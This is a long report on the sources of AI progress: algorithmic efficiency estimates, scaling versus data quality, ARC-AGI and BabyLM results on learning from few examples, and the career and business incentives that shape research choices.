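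The larger benefit came afterwards, because developers could use more data without paying for labels. Two years later OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Pretraining on unlabelled text is the clearest case of a learning principle allowing scale to improve results, and it came from the methods that Ng had called "other" in 2016. His advice to build products with the established methods was sound at the time, but by late 2019 Google's search engine was using a network pretrained on unlabelled text.

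### Putting a number on it

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress came from better methods, usually by estimating how much computing each improvement saves. A method that gets the same result with half the computing counts as a twofold gain.

Ho and colleagues collected results from more than 200 language models tested between 2012 and 2023 on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of mostly newspaper text. They started from DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's loss from its number of weights and training tokens. They assumed that better methods make each weight and each token more effective by a constant percentage every year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, fitting the percentages to the recorded losses and checking each version on results left out of the fit.

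Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so gains in N and D multiply. If better methods double both the effective number of weights and the effective number of tokens every 16 months, they double the effective computing every 8 months. Ho and colleagues found about that rate, which means that a given result needed about 2.8 times less computing each year. The uncertainty in the published version is wide, from 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, found a similar doubling time of nine months.

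Even at this speed, better methods mattered less than scale. Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes 60–95% of the gains to more computing and data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. This split comes from Shapley values, a way of sharing credit between factors that work together. Suppose an old model scores 10, more computing alone would raise it to 20, a better method alone would raise it to 12, and the two together raise it to 40. Adding the computing first would credit it with 10 points and the method with 20, while adding the method first would credit it with 2 points and the computing with 28. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 19 points to computing and 11 to the method. This is a fair convention, but however the credit is divided, 18 of the 30 points gained in this example come only from combining the two.

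Anson Ho's later article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists the weak points of his own estimate. The study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most computing also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the two effects, and one critic calculated that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times lower. The study covers only pretraining, and it attributes to better algorithms any progress that computing and the amount of data don't explain, including gains from cleaner data. Different groups' estimates of the rate range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is about 10 times, though he says it might change from day to day.

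He finds that guess suspicious too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### Ideas that need scale

At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains by training small models with and without the best-known improvements. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, made the models 7.9 times more efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, so some of the improvements must overlap.

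They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. For a better level it needed 29 times as much, and at the budgets of 2017 they estimate about 77 times. Most other refinements gave the same small advantage at every size. Extending the curves to a typical large budget of 2023, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times, as follows:

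352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of text and network size) × 2.6 (everything else)

On this account, two ideas produced nearly all of the measured progress, and their value kept growing because developers kept spending more. The "3 times a year" figure therefore also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

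The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is more than 10,000 times larger than any tested. LSTMs might also do better with as much tuning as transformers have had. The experiment is still better evidence than a fit to other people's results, because only the method changed between runs.

### The part that is data

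In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and J. Han tested the effect of better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They took one publicly documented recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. By 2025, better text had cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold.

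This supports Ng's claim that careful work on data can do more than work on the model, but Patel and Han warn against reading too much into it. A small model has limited capacity, so low-quality training text harms it more than it harms a large one. Many improvements to recipes were also meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. And most of the text collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of gain can't continue indefinitely.

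Scale looks much more important for the best language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score on a hard exam depends on its training computing, release date and developer. The computing used to train the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field became only 7.5 times more efficient, and computing explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. For smaller models, however, shared progress and companies' own techniques accounted for most of a 50-fold fall in the computing that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score.

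Nearly all of these models are transformers that were first trained to predict text, so the study measures how much scale contributed after the main ideas were in place. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote this study and those by Gundlach and colleagues and Ho and colleagues, so the three aren't fully independent.

### Falling prices

Progress can also be measured by the cost of using a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

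This figure is useful to anyone building a product, but it is weak evidence of where the gains came from. Prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete, and some companies may be selling below cost. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. This pattern fits the idea that companies briefly charge a premium for something new.

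### Sutskever's ages

Sutskever, who co-wrote both the AlexNet paper and the 2018 OpenAI paper, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Pretraining had given companies a reliable way to improve models with more data and computing, which made it a much safer investment than research. But the data is finite, and he doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

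Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. Lake and Chollet would attribute this largely to people's innate knowledge. Sutskever agrees that evolution may have prepared us well for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he suspects that people have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it is but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't test them.

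Sutskever also argued that researchers don't need the largest computers to develop new ideas, since AlexNet used two graphics chips and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became important only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Patel's point. If the best ideas look only modestly better at small scale, a small laboratory may find one and not realise how good it is.

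The division into ages is a useful simplification, but computing grew quickly throughout the first period, and important ideas arrived during the second. These included Chinchilla in 2022 and, in September 2024, the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Sutskever regards the growth of reinforcement learning as a move from one kind of scaling to another.

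Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls computing the key to AI progress, though it says algorithms and data are important too. Companies have acted on the same belief. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's is growing about threefold.

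Progress continued in 2026, as Sutskever had expected when he clarified that current methods would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Reasoning models show how hard it is to separate the effect of new ideas from that of scaling. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. So a change in how models learn more than doubled the pace, and developers then spent heavily on extending the new method.

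Some evidence supports the claim that something is missing. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research group's work is a narrow sample, though, and the failures don't show whether the remedy is a new principle or more scaling.

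## Whether models trained on vast data can learn new things from little

Ng agrees with his critics most on Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people. Nobody disputes that a network starting from random weights needs far more examples than a person does. The dispute is over whether a network already trained on trillions of words can learn a skill its training didn't cover from a few examples or a few hours of practice, as an adult can. A fair test should use an unfamiliar skill, measure how much the system practises, and check whether it still has the skill later.

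### In the prompt and in the weights

A language model can adapt its answers to a few examples of a task in its prompt, the text it reads before answering, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It became famous in 2020 because OpenAI's GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading a handful of examples. The effect is temporary, but lasting learning requires adjusting the weights, which usually takes thousands of examples.

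Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, tested in-context learning on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave models parts of a linguist's grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. Translating from English into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for overlap with a correct translation, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole book at once, did about as well as the person. However, Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example sentences and almost none from its explanations of grammar.

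Models can be inflexible in using facts trained into their weights. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the models did no better than chance. Models that had the fact in the prompt could answer questions about it in both directions. Researchers at Google DeepMind confirmed in 2025 that models generally draw more inferences from facts in a prompt than from the same facts trained into the weights. They narrowed the gap by having a model write out the inferences and adding those to the training text. Current models can therefore use a new fact flexibly or store it permanently, but they have difficulty doing both from one exposure, which people can often do.

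Some systems fall between the two. In test-time training, a program makes altered copies of the few examples in a new problem, briefly adjusts the model's weights on them, answers, and usually discards the adjustments. Other systems leave the weights unchanged and store what they learn in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play an unfamiliar game and write down confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agents can still use these files after the model's working memory fills up and is reset.

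### The ARC puzzles

Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to measure how efficiently a system learns, and it has become the main testing ground for this question. In one of its public puzzles, the "before" grids show green shapes on a black background, and in the "after" grids some of the black cells have turned yellow. The solver has to infer from these pairs that yellow fills whatever green completely encloses. The first pair, a green ring with a yellow centre, could also suggest that the middle of any shape turns yellow, but other pairs rule this out because the cells inside shapes with gaps stay black. The solver then has to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every cell correct.

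People find such puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that Chollet and Knoop set up to run contests on the puzzles, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden test of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, has puzzles that require several steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper by the foundation, people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The foundation claims that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, not that a typical person would solve them all.

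The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written commands. A system using test-time training reached 53.5% in 2024. That December an early version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored over 75%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* put o3's cost at $27 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person, and argued that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to that score. Low scores from models without reasoning training support this. In mid-2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4% on the same test, according to ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*.

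On ARC-AGI-2, scores began close to zero and the cost varied enormously.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, used a model with only 4 billion weights, many computer-generated puzzles, and test-time training. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard. In the 2026 contest, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware, four teams finished above 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four modest graphics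 chips for 12 hours, or about 12 minutes of one chip's time for each of the 240 puzzles.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player gets a simple game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells instead of a puzzle with examples, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out from the results what each action does and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

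The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, and thinking does not count as an action. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Since each action gives the player one new piece of evidence about the game, the score is a fairly direct measure of sample efficiency.

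The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. That month The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous for a model that could refute conjectures in mathematics. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's highest setting in the second set-up used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

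The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this change's effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official set-up, but Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

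Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing any weights. Their software has a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, correct it and then use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official set-up and 95.35% in theirs. The team ran the tests itself and reran low-scoring games at a higher setting, so the second score is somewhat inflated. But that doesn't explain such a large increase, so the weights could already support far more learning than the official score reflected, once people supplied a good procedure for using them.

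Astra did much of this without being told to. It invented a shorthand for the objects in a game and the order of its planned moves. In another test, a maze with guards where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for fighting, then a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it vindicating to see an OpenAI system build symbolic models of a world, which he had urged for years. He also said the key question was how robust the ability is.

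The 99.9% run learned with few actions but cost $18,817. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $18 a game. At that rate, $18,817 would have paid for over 1,000 completed games, far more than the test contains.

Still, these results are the best evidence so far that a system trained on vast data can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, at least within a prompt. They also weaken Lake and colleagues' suspicion that training a network of fixed design might never be enough.

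### How unfamiliar the puzzles were

The test measures learning only to the extent that its puzzles are new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the two earlier sets no longer measure learning cleanly, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. Millions of such puzzles would cover the range of possible rules so densely that a model would have little left to work out. As evidence, the paper cites reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*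 also describes laboratories tuning their systems to the puzzles.

The leaderboard gives some support to this suspicion. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three tests. The games in ARC-AGI-3 may be harder for smaller models because they require exploration and a long memory. But if high scores on the static puzzles in the first two tests measured a general ability to learn new rules, one would expect these models to do better on the games.

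Astra's result is harder to dismiss. The foundation kept its test games hidden and checked that each one was new. It judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. But sample games had been public for six months by September, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The foundation doesn't regard the result as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

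The paper also claims more generally that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The contrast seems overstated, since people also reason much better about subjects they know. But a person usually has some idea of how to start an unfamiliar job, and the question is whether models do too when nobody has built a checker for it.

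### Very small networks

Some networks not trained on web text can also solve ARC puzzles. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers, and applies the same two layers repeatedly to update the numbers and then improve the draft, for up to 16 rounds. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won the foundation's 2025 prize for best paper. In mid-2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 3.8% on ARC-AGI-2, although the comparison is rough because the small network's results are for the public puzzles.

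Its training set was small but not tiny. She used around a thousand puzzles and made up to 1,000 altered copies of each by swapping colours and turning or shifting the grids. The set included the example pairs from the puzzles she tested it on, but not their answers. The network also learns a separate code for every puzzle, so it needs more training before it can attempt a new one, whereas a person can answer after reading the examples.

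CompressARC, another prizewinner, is closer to learning from nothing. It has no prior training, and fits a small network to a single puzzle while searching for the shortest description of its grids. ARC Prize reports that it solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. Its program searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. By late 2026, a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

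These results show that some reasoning from a few examples doesn't need web-scale pretraining, and that a good design can greatly reduce the data needed. They don't show that a small network can learn new things in general. Swapping colours and rotating grids builds in the researchers' knowledge that colours are interchangeable and direction often doesn't matter. It would be harder to make a million harmless alterations to an insurance claim. The networks also solve only grid puzzles, and the large models are now far better at those.

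### How much text a person needs

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Villalobos and colleagues put the largest training sets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, roughly 90,000 to 300,000 times what a child hears by that age. If training sets have since grown at the rate they projected, the ratio in 2026 is between 500,000 and 2 million. Readers of a post by Dwarkesh Patel on this subject argued over a similar, million-fold gap.

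One possible explanation is that the brain is a larger network, with about 100 trillion connections. Patel replied that size would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, which can be checked with DeepMind's Chinchilla formula. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.34 for network size and 0.28 for text. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and text, the loss due to limited size is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the loss due to limited text. An infinitely large network would remove the loss due to limited size, so the loss due to limited text could grow 1.82-fold with no change in the total. This requires 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text, which would still leave a 100,000-fold gap at more than 10,000-fold.

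Two replies to Patel are somewhat persuasive. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next word, so the amount of text needed to reach a given loss isn't a fair measure of what people learn. There might also be a threshold at which a small fall in loss makes a model learn much faster from its prompt, which the formula can't account for.

### Whether evolution and childhood count

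Supporters of scale often argue that the comparison leaves out most of a person's training. LeCun's teenage driver has already spent 16 years moving around and watching things, and inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model that both meet something new, as in the ARC games.

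Childhood clearly counts as prior training, as LeCun's estimate of what a four-year-old has seen implies. Evolution is more complicated because everything it passes on has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A network with 70 billion weights, stored in the usual two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain anything like the detailed knowledge in a trained network, but it could contain a good starting design and an efficient way of learning.

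Evolution then looks more like the search for a learning principle than like training data. That supports Ng's critics on one point, since it suggests that a compact and much more efficient way of learning exists. It doesn't show how to find one, and evolution's search took a vast number of trials. The argument also leaves open how much of people's ability to learn from little comes from inherited assumptions about objects and other people, as Lake and Chollet would expect, and how much from a better general method, as Sutskever suspects.

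### Training on a child's share of text

BabyLM tests the difference directly by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter version. More than half of the text in the first round was transcribed speech, such as conversations with children and film dialogue. Entrants could change the model's design, the training method or the order of the text, and the organisers scored the models on grammar and on understanding short passages.

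*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reported that the winning network did better on the combined tests than models trained on trillions of words. So the gap in grammar is much smaller than the difference in training text suggests, and better design can close most of it. The tests didn't cover knowledge of the world or long chains of reasoning, which the large models get from their extra text. Many entrants trained their networks on simple sentences first and harder ones later, as a child might hear them, but this usually helped little or not at all.

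The second round, in 2024, added a contest for learning from pictures and text together, in which no entry beat the organisers' baseline. The best model in the text contests combined two kinds of prediction, guessing the next word and filling in hidden ones. The organisers found that entries which used more computing generally scored higher. Computing can therefore partly substitute for data, so a contest that limits only the data doesn't remove the advantage of scale.

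### New proofs and easy questions

Both sides gained evidence on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that, if P and NP are different, no efficient method can tell the puzzles where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those where almost none can. It follows that, for many practical optimisation problems, no efficient method can even slightly beat the standard approximations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

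The proof is strong evidence against the claim that these systems only retrieve and blend what they have read, because its construction did not exist before. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* had described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach", a judgement that was soon out of date. But the proof is weak evidence about whether models can learn from little data. Developers train their models on a large share of the world's mathematics and then on huge numbers of problems with answers that a program can check. The system had practised proving theorems far more than any mathematician, so its success shows what heavy training in a skill can achieve.

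*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) gives the evidence on the other side. It has 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. The average fell to 86% when a question counted as solved only if the model was right on repeated tries and on close variants. Problems with seeing caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with these much less than with text.

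A person who understands a simple question rarely fails a slightly altered version of it, so the drop to 86% fits the view that some of models' skills are less robust than people's. But the exam doesn't measure learning, because it gives the model nothing new to learn and no practice. Most of the errors are in visual perception, and someone with poor eyesight would make similar ones without being a slow learner. The questions are also based on earlier failures, so they exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general.

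An experiment to settle this would have to control for what the model had practised beforehand. Researchers could choose a job whose rules and materials are newer than the model's training data and that no program can score automatically. They would then count the hours of instruction that the model and a group of people each need to do the job well. Ng's call-centre test comes fairly close to this, though he doesn't propose retesting the model a few weeks later, without its notes, to see whether it has kept the skill.

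## Prestige, money and access to data

Career and business incentives, as well as evidence, influence whether a researcher enlarges networks, cleans data or looks for a new way of learning. Researchers need work that will get them published and hired, and firms prefer methods that suit the data and computers they already have.

### The warnings Ng received

In Strickland's interview, Ng recalled that when he proposed Google Brain, a very senior person took him aside and warned him it would be bad for his career. Ng thought this person believed that scaling up alone couldn't bring progress, and that Ng should work on new network designs instead. Another senior researcher told him that CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's graphics chips, was too much trouble to be worth using. Ng persuaded the second person but not the first, and in 2022 he expected that both had since been convinced.

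Ng said that data-centric AI had met the same mixture of reactions as scaling, with some people seeing nothing new in it and others thinking it was the wrong direction. The parallel is a weak argument, because people also raise these objections to ideas that fail, and Ng tells the story as someone whose bet on scaling succeeded. Still, around 2010 some senior researchers thought new designs were the respectable choice and scale was the risky one. Sutton and Sutskever now say the field puts too much into scaling and too little into new ideas.

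Ng won people over inside Google by improving products. In *AI Transformation Playbook*, a guide for executives, Ng (2018) explains that he chose Google's speech team as his first internal customer because its work was meaningful but less important to revenue than search or advertising. He worked with Google Maps next, and after these two successes he approached the advertising team. University researchers rarely have products to point to, so they have to convince conference reviewers.

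### What reviewers reward

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) examined 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's two leading conferences at the time. Of these, 148 included experiments, and 34 of those used only artificial data or small standard datasets from an archive at the University of California, Irvine. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results for the field that the data came from. Such interpretation matters because the accuracy needed depends on the use, so 80% may be enough for telling irises apart, but someone picking mushrooms to eat might want 99% or more.

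Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, blamed incentives. Reviewers wanted a "machine learning contribution", which they often took to mean a new algorithm or theoretical analysis. Researchers got little credit for finding a problem worth solving, deciding what data to collect or persuading anyone to use the result. This supports Ng's view that the field neglects applications. But a small variation on an old algorithm could also count as a contribution if it did slightly better on the standard datasets, so this doesn't suggest that reviewers were encouraging the search for new learning principles.

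In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined the merits that researchers claim for their work in successful papers. They took 100 of the most cited papers from the two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities praised in each.

| Quality | Share of papers that praised it |
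|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Only 15% of the papers explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 68% didn't mention one. The "efficiency" category includes learning from less data or fewer labels, so the field gives some credit for the goal Ng's critics care about. Two people labelling the same paper agreed only moderately on its values, but the ranking of values was more consistent. Highly cited papers aren't typical, but they are the ones younger researchers are most likely to imitate.

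These studies describe what researchers praise but are weaker evidence of why. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to other areas of computer science but leaves to future work whether values are associated with funding, seniority or citations.

In his 2016 talk, Ng advised comparing a medical system with a team of expert doctors, but he remarked that people writing papers like to claim they have passed human level, and a typical doctor is easier to beat. He also thought universities had neglected the problem of training data that differs from the data a product receives in use. Success with this problem is partly luck, so it is hard to study systematically, but it matters a great deal to anyone building a product.

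### The low standing of data work

The best evidence on data work comes from interviews. For the Google study *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as detecting cancer or landslides and preventing poaching. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes. Of the 53 people, 23 were based in or worked mainly on India, 16 the United States and 14 East and West Africa.

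The team looked for what it called data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later. It found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, a system trained on clean images of eyes failed in use when the pictures had specks of dust on them. A robotics project lost four months of medical data because collaborators changed how they recorded it without understanding the consequences. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

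The interviewees said that managers could rarely track improvements to data, so nobody rewarded them. New models led to publications and citations, which helped people get jobs. University courses had mostly used small, clean datasets, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch. The people who recorded the data often had even less reason to be careful. One health worker in India, who earned 3,000 rupees (about $40) a month, had stopped making an effort because careful records had never led to higher pay.

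Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of why people who know that data matters may still neglect it. But the 92% isn't an estimate for the whole field, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and concentrated on work where mistakes can hurt people and data is scarce. The interviews also can't show how much better the systems would have been if data work had carried more prestige.

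Some of this has changed. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, and Ng and his collaborators organised a workshop there on data-centric AI. A researcher can now build a career partly on datasets, although a separate track can suggest that such papers are second-class. Several conferences have also added tracks for applications. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) reports that papers in these tracks still tend to rely entirely on benchmark scores, whereas papers at a smaller conference on deployed AI, which has run for more than three decades, typically give more varied evidence that a system is useful.

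Companies now pay large sums for training data written by experts, so they value data more than reviewers once did. The money doesn't always reach the people who do the work, as with the Chinese order that passed through layers of subcontractors.

### Products that collect data

Ng's *AI Transformation Playbook*, a guide for companies, describes a "virtuous circle" that explains why scale suited some of them so well. A better product attracts more users, who generate more data, which makes the product better. In the guide's example, a search engine records which links people click after each query and uses the clicks to improve its results, which attracts more searchers. New competitors lack this record and find it hard to catch up.

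Part of the attraction is that users label the data without being asked, so labelling, the most expensive part of supervised learning, costs almost nothing. More than 600 million people used Baidu's services on mobile devices each month, according to Carey (2016), in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*. Baidu also ran a food delivery service, and Ng said its many past orders made it very good at predicting how long the next one would take.

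Companies also design products to gather data. Ng notes that Google and Baidu offer free services that earn nothing directly but produce data they can profit from elsewhere. In McKinsey's *How artificial intelligence and data add value to businesses*, he says he has launched a product in one region to collect data for use in the next, and compares this planning to a years-long chess game.

A small company can start the same loop in a field where no large company has the data. Ng's favourite example is Blue River, whose founders had taken his class at Stanford. They photographed cabbages and weeds on farms with their own cameras and trained a basic system for a tractor-drawn weeding machine. As farmers used the machine, it took more pictures, which improved the system. The tractor maker John Deere later bought the company for more than $300 million.

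The learning curves in this report suggest that the advantage from data is real but smaller than the loop implies. With the exponent that Baidu's researchers measured for speech recognition, a company with ten times as much data as its rival has half the reducible error. The rival can close some of that gap with a better network design or cleaner labels. A company can also collect the wrong data. Ng describes chief executives who overspent on low-value data, and one company that bought another for its many terabytes of data and then found the data useless.

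Baidu's organisation reflected this strategy. Ng put a team of computer systems engineers alongside the AI researchers, because larger networks required knowledge of supercomputers that few AI researchers had time to acquire. He also insisted that all user data go into one company-wide store. Teams could argue about privacy and who should have access, but not about whether to combine the data. He compared data to gunpowder, which is more powerful when more of it is in one place. For example, he says a factory's temperature records may explain a customer's complaint about a faulty phone two months later, but only if an engineer can see both.

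A single data store is efficient for engineers, but it also concentrates personal information, so who can access it matters more than Ng implies when he describes the engineering gains.

### The reply to "the Saudi Arabia of data"

By 2021 Ng was warning against the idea that data on this scale decides everything. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had called China "the Saudi Arabia of data" because its people order takeaway meals and pay by phone far more often than Americans. Ng dismissed this as hype in *Don't buy the 'big data' hype, says cofounder of Google Brain* (Gordon, 2021). He argued that vast datasets have few uses outside consumer internet companies, because records of web searches don't help a factory find defective parts and nobody has a million pictures of scratched smartphones. He expected AI to create even more value in traditional industries than on the consumer internet.

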